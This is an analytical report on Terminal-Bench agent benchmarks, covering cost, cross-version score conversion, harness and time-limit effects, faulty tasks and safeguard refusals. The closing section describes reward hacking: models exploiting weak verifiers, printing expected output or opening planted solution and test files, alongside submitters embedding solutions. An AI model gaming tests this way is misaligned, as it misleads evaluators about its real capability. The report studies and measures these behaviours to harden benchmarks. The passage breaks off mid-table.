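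Among Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1 used fewer tokens than Fable 5, but Opus 5.5 used more than Opus 5 and still cost less. Token counts are a poor guide to cost because some tokens are far cheaper than others. GPT-6 Astra's run averaged about $2.20 per million tokens, though the model's standard price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Most of the tokens must have been cached input, which is text the developer had stored from earlier in the session and charged at $1 per million tokens.

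Agents with similar scores can also work in different ways. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions than Fable 5 but used about half the tokens and cost about 40% less. Most runs on 4.0 used the highest effort setting, so a developer with a simpler job would probably pay less than the table shows.

Each attempt costs more on newer versions of Terminal-Bench, even though newer models have made each version cheaper to run. Vals AI paid an average of $0.88 per test for Opus 4.8 on version 2.0. The same model's run on version 4.0 works out to nearly $20 per attempt, more than twenty times as much. Some of the difference may be because Vals AI used Terminus 2 and the later run used Claude Code, but the tasks in 4.0 are also longer. GPT-5.5 averaged less than eight minutes per test on 2.0, while 4.0 allows eight hours.

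Prices fell again in November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 each cost 20% less per token than the models they replaced, and OpenAI cut Astra's price for cached input by 60%. If GPT-6.2 Astra used the same tokens as GPT-6 Astra did on 4.0, its run would cost 20% to 60% less than $3,300, and probably more than 20% less because so much of the input is cached. The actual saving could be greater, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra and Sol both get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

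## How can a rate be measured when the test keeps changing?

Claude Fable 5, working in Claude Code, scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. Because the model was the same, the differences come almost entirely from the tests. A graph joining the best scores on successive versions would therefore mix changes in the agents with changes in the tasks. Separating the two requires a scale on which equal gains represent roughly the same improvement, and a way to convert scores between versions using models tested on both.

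### Percentage points and log-odds

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so equal gains in percentage points can represent very different improvements. A model that goes from 50% to 60% eliminates a fifth of its failures, while one that goes from 80% to 90% eliminates half. Changes to the task list also make scores harder to compare over time. Scores fall when the benchmark's makers remove tasks that every model solves or add harder tasks.

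Log-odds correct for the ceiling. If p is the pass rate, then:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction is the ratio of passes to failures, and ln is the natural logarithm. A pass rate of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 1.39, 90% gives 2.20 and 20% gives −1.39. Going from 80% to 90% adds 0.81, about twice the 0.41 added by going from 50% to 60%. The record on version 2.1 rose from 83.2% to 87.4% between May and September 2026, a gain of 0.34 in log-odds, which is about the same as a rise from 50% to 58%.

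The log-odds scale works badly near 0% and 100%. With 330 attempts, a model that cuts its failures from two to one gains 0.70 in log-odds, as much as a model that goes from 50% to 67%, though the first gain could easily be luck. A perfect score has no finite log-odds. The scale also assumes that 100% is attainable, so if some tasks are faulty, it understates gains near the top.

### Six models on two versions

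Terminal-Bench published scores for six models on both version 2.1 and version 3.0. The table shows log-odds in brackets. The last two columns show what two simple conversion rules would predict for version 3.0.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Drop in log-odds | Predicted by a constant drop | Predicted by a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% (1.64) | 33.8% (−0.67) | 2.32 | 26% | 33% |
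| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (1.32) | 21.1% (−1.32) | 2.64 | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% (1.29) | 20.8% (−1.34) | 2.63 | 20% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% (1.34) | 17.8% (−1.53) | 2.87 | 20% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% (1.08) | 14.6% (−1.77) | 2.84 | 16% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% (1.14) | 14.3% (−1.79) | 2.93 | 17% | 15% |

Models' log-odds drop by 2.32 to 2.93 between versions 2.1 and 3.0, so version 3.0 is not harder by a fixed amount. Subtracting the average drop, 2.70, from each model's log-odds on 2.1 predicts a score of 26% for Fable 5, which is 8 points too low, and scores that are too high for the two weakest models.

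A better rule needs a second parameter, for how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. The straight line that best fits the six models is close to this:

log-odds on 3.0 = 2 × (log-odds on 2.1) − 4

The 2 means a gap between two models is about twice as wide on 3.0 as on 2.1. For example, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are 0.51 apart on 2.1 and 1.12 apart on 3.0. The line roughly halves the average error of the predictions, from 3.0 points to 1.4. It also implies that a model needs about 88% on 2.1 to reach 50% on 3.0. Scores above 50% on 3.0 therefore correspond to the last 12 points on 2.1, where faulty tasks and chance make models hard to tell apart.

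Six models are too few to estimate the line precisely. Snorkel AI lists margins of 2.3 to 3.2 points for their scores on 2.1, or 0.14 to 0.18 in log-odds. The drops for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna differ by 0.61, with a chance error of between 0.2 and 0.3. Chance alone probably doesn't explain that difference, although picking the two most extreme models out of six exaggerates it. Removing Fable 5 alone lowers the line's slope from 2.0 to 1.6, which is still above the slope of 1 that a constant drop would give.

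The line also cannot explain why Grok 4.5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 on 2.1 but behind it on 3.0, because an upward-sloping line keeps the models in the same order. Grok 4.5 led by only 0.4 points on 2.1, so that lead may have been due to chance. If the reversal instead reflects the broader mix of work in 3.0, no single measure of ability would fit both tests.

### Unchanged models, different scores

Smaller revisions should be easier to link, because most of the tasks stay the same. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both 2.0 and 2.1, which differ in 28 of their 89 tasks. The order of the agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The best-fitting line, this time in percentage points, was:

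score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × (score on 2.0)

An agent that scores 60% on version 2.0 should therefore score about 64.5% on version 2.1. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code went from 58.0% to 70.1%, more than 7 points above the line, while the two weakest agents scored lower on 2.1 than on 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little to help agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

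Version 4.0 kept 66 of the 74 tasks in 3.0, repaired some of them and allowed more time and computing power. The table shows five models with scores on both versions.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% | +0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | +0.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | +0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | +0.14 |
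| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% | −0.19 |

Four of the five scores rose, but removing eight tasks explains little of the increase. Opus 5 scored 42.7% on 3.0, which is equivalent to solving 31.6 of the 74 tasks. Every current model always solved two of the removed tasks, so excluding those leaves 29.6. Even if Opus 5 had never solved any of the other six, it would have scored only 45% on the remaining 66 tasks. The other 9 points must come from the repairs, the larger allowances and chance.

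The best-fitting line here multiplies log-odds on 3.0 by 1.4 and adds 0.57, so 4.0 seems to separate these models even more sharply. The slope depends a good deal on Sonnet 5, whose low score may be partly due to a setting. Terminal-Bench had not turned on an option that allows longer outputs, and it found that Sonnet 5 struggled to stay within its output token limit.

Applying the two lines in turn converts a score on 2.1 into a prediction for 4.0. GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't used to fit either line, scored 87.4% on 2.1. That predicts 60% on 4.0, and it scored 58.2%. Other predictions are much worse. Vals AI measured Opus 5 at 84.6% on 2.1, which predicts 44% on 4.0, but it scored 53.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.8% predicts 50%, but it scored 37.3%. Vals AI used a different harness, Terminus 2, but the bigger problem is that the conversion magnifies small errors. An error of one point at 86% on 2.1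 becomes about six points near the middle of the scale on 4.0.

The conversion is more useful for comparing rates of progress than for predicting one model's score. The table shows how fast the best score rose on each version.

| Version | Points a month | Log-odds a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5.8 | 0.28 |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | 5.3 | 0.23 |

Progress on 2.1 looks about five times slower than on 4.0 when measured in points, but less than three times slower in log-odds. Multiplying the log-odds rate on 2.1 by both slopes (2 × 1.4), to adjust for the difference in sharpness, raises it to 0.24 a month, almost the same as the rate on 4.0. The apparent slowdown in the summer of 2026 could therefore be an effect of the test.

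The same conversion would put progress on 2.0 at about 0.8 a month on the 4.0 scale, more than three times the recent rate. That figure is much less reliable because the line between 2.1 and 3.0 is based on models that scored between 75% and 84% on 2.1, while progress on 2.0 started from about 50%. Part of the rise on 2.0 also came from better harnesses.

### How Epoch AI joins many tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the same principle on a larger scale in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI compares the index to chess ratings, in which both players and puzzles can have a rating. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

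score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In log-odds, the score is α × (C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side. When the same models take two benchmarks, their log-odds on one plotted against their log-odds on the other should form a straight line, whose steepness is the ratio of the two slopes. The 2 in the conversion from version 2.1 to 3.0 is an estimate of that ratio.

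Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same progress on the index would therefore look sudden on ARC-AGI and gradual on WeirdML.

A statistical procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best explain all the scores together. This works only because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, there are 41 benchmarks. A model is included if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about how good a model is. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

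Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a value of 155.6, and Fable 5, from June, has 161.0. On a benchmark where Opus 4.6 scored 50%, that gain would take Fable 5 to 61% with WeirdML's slope or 76% with ARC-AGI's. Both values are quite uncertain, with ranges of 152 to 163 for Opus 4.6 and 158 to 169 for Fable 5. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's value can also change when new results for other models are added.

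*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the method to measure the pace of progress. It fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the best models' capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The paper also tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up. The method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of those cases on average, so the finding needs support from other evidence.

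The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, though often a good approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained about 81% of the variation between models. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. This limits comparisons between command-line work and screen control, because a general index averages out the differences between them.

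New, hard benchmarks are also difficult to rate. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data don't show how capable a model must be to score 50%. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, and correcting the estimate would require results from stronger models.

The index also has the weaknesses of its sources. Developers may publish only their best results or train with particular benchmarks in mind. For Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI takes its data from the version 2.0 leaderboard, and its model pages show only the best harness for each model, so an improvement in the harness can be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

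### Rerun, regrade or reuse

The Terminal-Bench team now expects to change the benchmark's tasks regularly. Ryan Marten, who leads the project, argues in its *Continuous Benchmarks* that benchmarks should be maintained like software. The version number shows how each change affects the leaderboard. When the first number changes, agents rerun tasks; when the second changes, a program regrades saved work; and when only the third changes, the old results stand.

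Each task has its own version number, and the largest change to any task determines how the benchmark's version number changes. Suppose a release rewrites the instructions for one of the 66 tasks and corrects the verifier for another. Each model then needs five new attempts at the first task and regrading of its five attempts at the second, while its other 320 results stand. The benchmark still gets a new major version number. A higher number therefore doesn't mean a harder test, and version 4.0 was easier than 3.0 for most of the models in the table above. Terminal-Bench acknowledges that this numbering may confuse people who expect a new major version to be a sequel.

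A task is retired as saturated only when every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. If there were eight such models, each with a 98% chance of passing a task on any attempt, the chance that all 40 attempts would succeed is only 45%. The rule would therefore probably keep a task that hardly distinguishes between models. Only two tasks met the standard for version 4.0. Removing only those two from 3.0 would have lowered Opus 5's score from 42.7% to about 41%.

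The main argument for continuous change is that the benchmark's makers cannot find every fault before release. A typical task in version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code. Justin Bauer of Snorkel AI, who reviewed tasks for the benchmark, reports in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that a few tasks passed every check before release but were impossible as written. In some, the instructions conflicted with the verifier, and in others the time limit was too short. If such faults are not fixed, a stronger model may score no higher than a weaker one even though its work is better. Regular changes also let the makers add harder tasks before the leading scores bunch near the top.

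Marten also explains why benchmark makers have avoided frequent updates. They want the leading AI companies to adopt their tests and would rather not advertise the flaws, while the companies and their customers want simple comparisons without many versions. Reruns are also expensive, at up to $9,600 per model on 4.0, so older models tend to be dropped, which leaves fewer models with scores on both the old and new versions. GPT-5.5 led version 2.1 when it came out, but it was not among the eight models in the launch results for 3.0.

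Choosing tasks by how current models perform can also bias the measured rate. Version 3.0 was meant to contain tasks that the best models mostly failed. Some of those failures were probably due to bad luck or to weaknesses peculiar to the models tested. A newer model does not share that disadvantage, so its first score on the test may exaggerate the improvement. Over a longer period, regularly replacing easy tasks with hard ones could hold the best score near 50% while agents kept improving, and the leaderboard alone would show no progress.

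Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases, each tied to an exact copy of every task, with a public record of what changed. Researchers could then link scores across versions by running a new model on an old version or an old model on a new one. However, a test can still change when its files stay the same. Terminal-Bench found that nine tasks in version 2.0 relied on outside software or data that had since changed, even though that version used fixed container images. A model tested on version 2.0 in April 2026 may therefore have faced a slightly different test from one tested in November 2025.

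## How much do the harness, time limits and faulty tasks affect scores?

On one version of Terminal-Bench, changing only the harness moved a model's score by 20 points or more, and repairing faulty tasks moved one agent's score by 12 points. Those shifts equal several months of progress at the recent pace of about 5 points a month. Time limits explain much of the harness effect, because a slow harness runs out of time on tasks that its model could finish. Refusals by a model's safeguards also lower some scores, and how much depends on how the evaluator counts them.

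### One model in several harnesses

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found wide differences when running GPT-5.4 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with an hour for each task.

| Harness | Type | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Open-source coding agent | 47.2% |
| Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench's own harness | 62.9% |
| Bare shell | A single tool that runs commands | 69.7% |
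| Codex CLI | OpenAI's own harness | 71.9% |
| Evolved harness | Bare shell improved by automated search | 77.0% |

The top score isn't a fair comparison, because the search tuned that harness on the same 89 tasks. The three ready-made harnesses still differ by up to 25 points. Their scores correspond to 42, 56 and 64 of the 89 tasks, which is consistent with a single run of each. Chance could explain several points of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The bare shell beat both OpenCode and Terminus 2, so extra tools and longer prompts don't always help.

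OpenCode can do well with other models, despite its low score. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four other models in four harnesses on the same benchmark. With a MiniMax model, OpenCode came first, 18.0 points ahead of DeepAgents. Its average score across the four models was only 1.3 points behind that of the leader, Pi.

Small technical faults can produce large gaps of this kind. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the software that connects it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full one. In Liu and Han's own runs on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in existing programs, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than two other harnesses with one Qwen model, probably because it did not continue responses that the model's output limit had cut off. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored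 14 points higher than one of those two harnesses.

Liu and Han also ran the same model in the same harness twice, a check that most harness comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as switching harnesses. Averaged over seven models, no harness had a clear lead. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that scores from single runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed. A gain of 2 or 3 points that a harness maker reports from one run may therefore be due to chance.

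Chance doesn't explain the gap between Codex CLI and Terminus 2, however. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex CLI on version 2.1 at the standard time limits. The largest gap for any OpenAI model they tested was 29.9 points. When they raised the time limits to 32 times the standard, the gap mostly closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank from about 30 points to 5 for GPT-5.4 mini. Terminus 2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower. This may be why the two harnesses were only 9 points apart in the runs by Lin and colleagues, which allowed an hour per task, although those runs also used a lower reasoning setting.

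### Why ShellBench found a smaller effect

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in each of five harnesses on everyday jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The median gap was 47.9 points between the best and worst models in the same harness, and 8.3 points between the best and worst harnesses for the same model. The average scores of the five harnesses were all between 42.2% and 44.7%.

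The contrast comes partly from the choice of models and the number of harnesses. The models ranged from small, cheap ones to the strongest available, and a group of eighteen would usually have a wider range than a group of five (about 1.6 times as wide, if both follow the same normal distribution). Among the five highest-scoring models, the median spread was 7.9 points across models and 9.6 across harnesses. Picking the top five by score narrows the gap between models, but many customers also consider only the top models, and for them the choice of harness could matter as much as the choice of model.

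The averages also hide large effects in some combinations of model and harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. In Claude Code, 18.9% of its attempts failed every criterion for the task, compared with at most 0.4% in each of the other four harnesses. Koc and colleagues treat this as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. A compatibility problem is a more likely cause than a lack of ability, since the same model could do the work in the other harnesses.

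Several differences in design may explain why the typical effect was smaller than on Terminal-Bench. Each combination of model and harness had 900 attempts, so chance exaggerated the gaps less. The attempts were also probably much shorter, which would have made a slow harness less likely to run out of time. Attempts by GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $1.10 each, against about $10 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The five harnesses also didn't include OpenCode or Terminus 2, the two weakest for GPT-5.4 in the earlier comparison.

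### What automated search gained

Some researchers let AI agents improve the harness. The agents run it on a set of tasks, examine the failures, edit its prompts, tools or memory, and repeat. Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds of this in about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%.

Lin and colleagues then added the parts of the new harness to the bare shell one at a time. A memory file of lessons from earlier runs raised the score to 75.3%, new tools to 73.0%, and middleware (code that intervenes between the agent's actions) to 71.9%. The new system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness raised the score by only 7.3. They think that several parts prompted the same final checks, which used up the agent's limited steps.

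This search used the same tasks for tuning and scoring, so it could have found tricks that work only on those tasks, which testing on other tasks would reveal. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave their search system, Arbor, 36 tasks from version 2.0 for development and kept 53 for testing. Arbor raised the test score from 69.8% to 77.4%, or from 37 tasks to 41. However, it adopted only changes that improved the test score, so the test tasks weren't fully separate from the search. Claude Code, given the same assignment and 48-hour limit, reached 75.0% on the development tasks but 71.7% on the test tasks.

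*Self-Harness* (2026) found larger gains with three open models, which started from much lower scores. The test scores are consistent with a set of only 21 tasks, each attempted twice, so they are imprecise.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method of Lin and colleagues on version 2.1 and separated the tasks more strictly, with 45 for the search, 10 for selecting the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average score of three models was the same before and after the search. However, the method had less chance to succeed because the researchers ran a shorter search of five rounds and switched off a component that looked up existing harness designs.

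| Study | Model | Test tasks | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Same tasks as the search | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | — | Used to accept changes | 69.8% | 77.4% | 7.5 |
| *Self-Harness* | MiniMax M2.5 | Held out | 40.5% | 61.9% | 21.4 |
| *Self-Harness* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Held out | 23.8% | 38.1% | 14.3 |
| *Self-Harness* | GLM-5 | Held out | 42.9% | 57.1% | 14.2 |
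| Wang and colleagues | Average of three | Held out | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

A better harness seems to help weaker models most. When Lin and colleagues used their finished harness with other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.1 points from 51.7%, while GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points at each of two other reasoning settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a strong model can solve.

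Wang and colleagues also compared the search with making more attempts on the same budget. When the program could use the tests to pick a successful attempt out of five, the models passed 82.0% of all 89 tasks on average. A single attempt in the evolved harness passed 69.7%. Without access to the tests, a model choosing among its own five attempts passed 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the evolved harness. A harness can therefore raise a score by making several attempts and selecting one, without improvement in the model or the harness's tools.

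### Time limits and computing resources

More than half of the failed attempts that Buchanan and colleagues examined on version 2.1 had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, though the models in each harness also differed. An attempt that runs out of time can still pass, because the verifier checks the work the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of such attempts did. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, few attempts ran out of time, except those by small Qwen models. Most of the tasks that remained unsolved were beyond those agents for reasons other than time.

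Memory limits can also affect scores. If a program needs more memory than its container allows, the system stops it, and an agent installing software or compiling code can lose its work. Task writers for version 2.0 based the memory limits on their own usage, and some limits were too low even for the reference solution. Buchanan and colleagues report that the Chinese developer Z.ai raised Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 52.4% to 57.9% just by repairing the environments. One repair installed a package whose absence had crashed the agent. Another reduced the number of processor cores visible in one task, because an agent that used them all at once ran out of memory.

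Version 2.1 raised the limits that were too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier had needed. That leaves enough room for the reference solution, but an agent that takes a slower approach or uses more memory may still exceed the limits.

Version 4.0 used a method from Anthropic's 2026 post "Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals". Buchanan and colleagues cite the post as evidence that the computing set-up alone can shift scores. According to Terminal-Bench, the evaluator first runs the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then chooses a reasonable setting that does not affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who devised the method, ran these tests for version 4.0. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on version 2.0, it had already guaranteed each container the task's listed resources and let it use up to three times as much.

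Version 4.0 therefore has an eight-hour limit. The leading models now rarely or never reach it, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the output limit. If speed caused most of the gap between Codex CLI and Terminus 2, scores should differ less between harnesses on 4.0 than on 2.1. The longer limit also makes scores depend less on speed, since an agent that takes seven hours now gets the same credit as one that takes twenty minutes.

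Evaluators also have to decide how to treat attempts in which the computing system itself fails. Buchanan and colleagues excluded such attempts, about 27% of the total, from their analysis of failures. Lin and colleagues counted such attempts as failed. If the system failed in 27% of attempts and the model passed 80% of the rest, its score would be 80% with those attempts excluded and 58% with them counted as failed.

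### Faulty tasks in version 2.0

To find faults in version 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents collect user reports and records of earlier attempts, compare each task's instructions with its tests, and run the reference solution. The benchmark's maintainers then reviewed the proposed repairs and fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, including 14 whose faults earlier checks had missed. OpenAI audited another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that a similar share of the tasks, about 30%, are broken.

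The instructions and the verifier didn't match in 16 of the 28 tasks. In one, the goal was a faster database query, but the verifier also required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. Twelve tasks no longer worked properly because outside software or data had changed, and eight had problems with the environment or its resources. Some tasks had more than one kind of fault.

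A few repairs produced most of the change in scores:

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

In polyglot-c-py, the agent writes one file that works as a program in both C and Python. The makers changed only the tests, so the old tests must have been rejecting many correct answers. In overfull-hbox, by contrast, a broken environment had led the verifier to accept wrong answers.

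The changes in pass rate across all 28 tasks would raise the average score on the whole benchmark by 4.2 points, with 3.4 of those points coming from the five tasks with the largest increases. The effect on a single agent could be much larger. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gained 12 points. No agent moved more than three places in the ranking, but the measured rate of progress may still be unreliable, because a fault that blocks every agent lowers the best score without changing the order. Version 2.0 also probably understated the gap between older and newer models, because the repairs helped strong agents most.

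How a fault is repaired also affects a task's difficulty. When instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai's earlier revision added the missing requirement to the instructions. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues prefer changing the tests because telling the agent what they check can give away part of the answer.

Some faults may remain. Of the AI agents' 35 warnings, 20 matched the final repairs, and the agents missed eight of the repaired tasks. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because its own findings helped determine which tasks to repair.

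### Refusals and the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Anthropic's tests, although Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's report on the models, Fable 5's extra safeguards interrupted 20.9% of its attempts, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over. The report attributes the lower score to these handovers rather than to a difference in ability.

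If the two models did equally well on all other attempts, a loss of 3.7 points overall means that the pass rate on interrupted attempts was about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's would have been. Opus 4.8 must therefore have finished many of them successfully, which kept the loss fairly small. If Anthropic had counted every interrupted attempt as a failure, Fable 5's score would have fallen from 84.3% to between 63.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many of those attempts Opus 4.8 passed.

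Other evaluators had to make the same choice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code automatically switched to Opus 4.8, while a request sent directly through Anthropic's programming interface returned only a refusal. The evaluator could then retry with Opus 4.8 or record a failure. Retrying measures the product as a customer might use it, with help from a second model, while recording a failure counts the safeguards as part of Fable 5. Mythos 5's score is a better guide than either to what the underlying model could do without the safeguards.

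### How large must a gain be to credit the model?

If two scores come from the same benchmark version, harness, resources and treatment of refusals, chance is the main alternative explanation for a gain. On version 4.0, a gain of 5 to 7.5 points is enough to discount chance. Liu and Han reach a similar figure for SWE-bench Verified, where a comparison on 445 tasks would detect a real difference of about 5 points four times out of five. A comparison on 45 tasks would miss a real difference of about 12 points about half the time.

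A gain must be larger to be meaningful when the two scores come from different harnesses. ShellBench's median spread of 8.3 points across five harnesses corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6 points for a single harness and 5 points for the difference between two. Combined with the chance error on Terminal-Bench 4.0, this raises the threshold to 11 to 12 points. That figure assumes that harnesses affect Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores about as much as they affect ShellBench scores, which nobody has tested. On version 2.1, which has shorter time limits, even a 20-point gap between a model in Codex CLI and another in Terminus 2 could come entirely from the harness.

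| What differs besides the model | Gain needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, on version 4.0 | 5 to 7.5 points |
| The harness, on version 4.0 | 11 to 12 points |
| The harness, on version 2.1 | More than 20 points |
| The benchmark's tasks or resources | Run both models on the same version |

Scores on version 2.0 rose from about 50% with GPT-5 to 82.0% with GPT-5.5. That gain easily passes this test, since both models ran in Codex CLI. Codex CLI changed during those months, but that probably explains little of the 32-point gain. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 successive releases of one harness that found no significant improvement when the model stayed the same. Better models are therefore the main explanation, unless cheating or leaked solutions inflated the later score.

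On version 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10.9 points higher than Claude Opus 5. Both ran in Claude Code, so most of the gain probably comes from the model.

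## How much of the rise is cheating or leaked solutions?

Rule-breaking and weak verifiers probably account for at most about a fifth of the rise on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and a smaller share of the rise on version 4.0. Training on published solutions may also have raised scores, but that is much harder to detect.

A score can be too high for three reasons. A model may exploit a weak verifier, for example by writing a program that prints the expected output without calculating it. The people who submit an agent may break the rules, for example by building the answers into it. Or the solution may have leaked, so that the agent finds it online or the model saw it in training. Terminal-Bench uses "cheating" only for misconduct by submitters. It uses "reward hacking" for cases where a model exploits a loophole, including by looking up a solution during the test.

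### Violations on the leaderboard

The first known violation was fairly mild. OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock, ran the original Terminal-Bench with altered time limits. OpenBlock said it had not known this was against the rules. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits and took first place again.

OB-1 was also first on version 2.0 on 13 March 2026, when the developer of a rival agent examined it more closely. Monk Z (2026) reports in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* that key parts of OB-1's software later disappeared but survived in an archived copy. Terminal-Bench found that the software contained encrypted solutions and removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

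Terminal-Bench also removed Pilot, an agent from QuantFlow that had uploaded each task's tests during its set-up. QuantFlow called this an accident, and Terminal-Bench invited it to resubmit. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing a file of notes, and in several attempts it downloaded the solution into that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those attempts to 0. ForgeCode's 81.8%, the first score above 80% on version 2.0, may date from before that correction. If so, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, a month later, may have been the first to reach 80% without cheating.

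Under the new rules, submitters must provide a full record of every passing attempt. An AI judge reads these records, and any attempt it finds to be reward hacking scores 0, though submitters can challenge the finding. If the submitter cheated, the whole entry is removed.

### How many tasks have weak verifiers?

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for weak verifiers in 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. They told three models to pass the tests without solving the task as intended, and ran more than 40,000 attempts. After a second round of attacks on the 395 most suspicious tasks, they confirmed that 331 were exploitable, or 18% of the original 1,860. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 14 such tasks out of 89.

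These figures show what agents can do when told to attack, an instruction ordinary agents don't receive. Even with that instruction, a quarter of the passing attempts in the second round solved the task properly. The share was 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The number of exploitable tasks also depends on what researchers count as exploitable. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports 323 such tasks and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 409, although both report 3,632 successful exploits.

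### How often do models take shortcuts unprompted?

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put a folder containing the reference solution and the tests inside the agent's container for each of the 89 tasks in version 2.1. Software recorded whether the agent opened those files. The researchers then repeated the experiment with increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent opened the solution or the tests.

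| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "An information leak may exist" | "Do not access solution or test files" | "Don't read" the folder |
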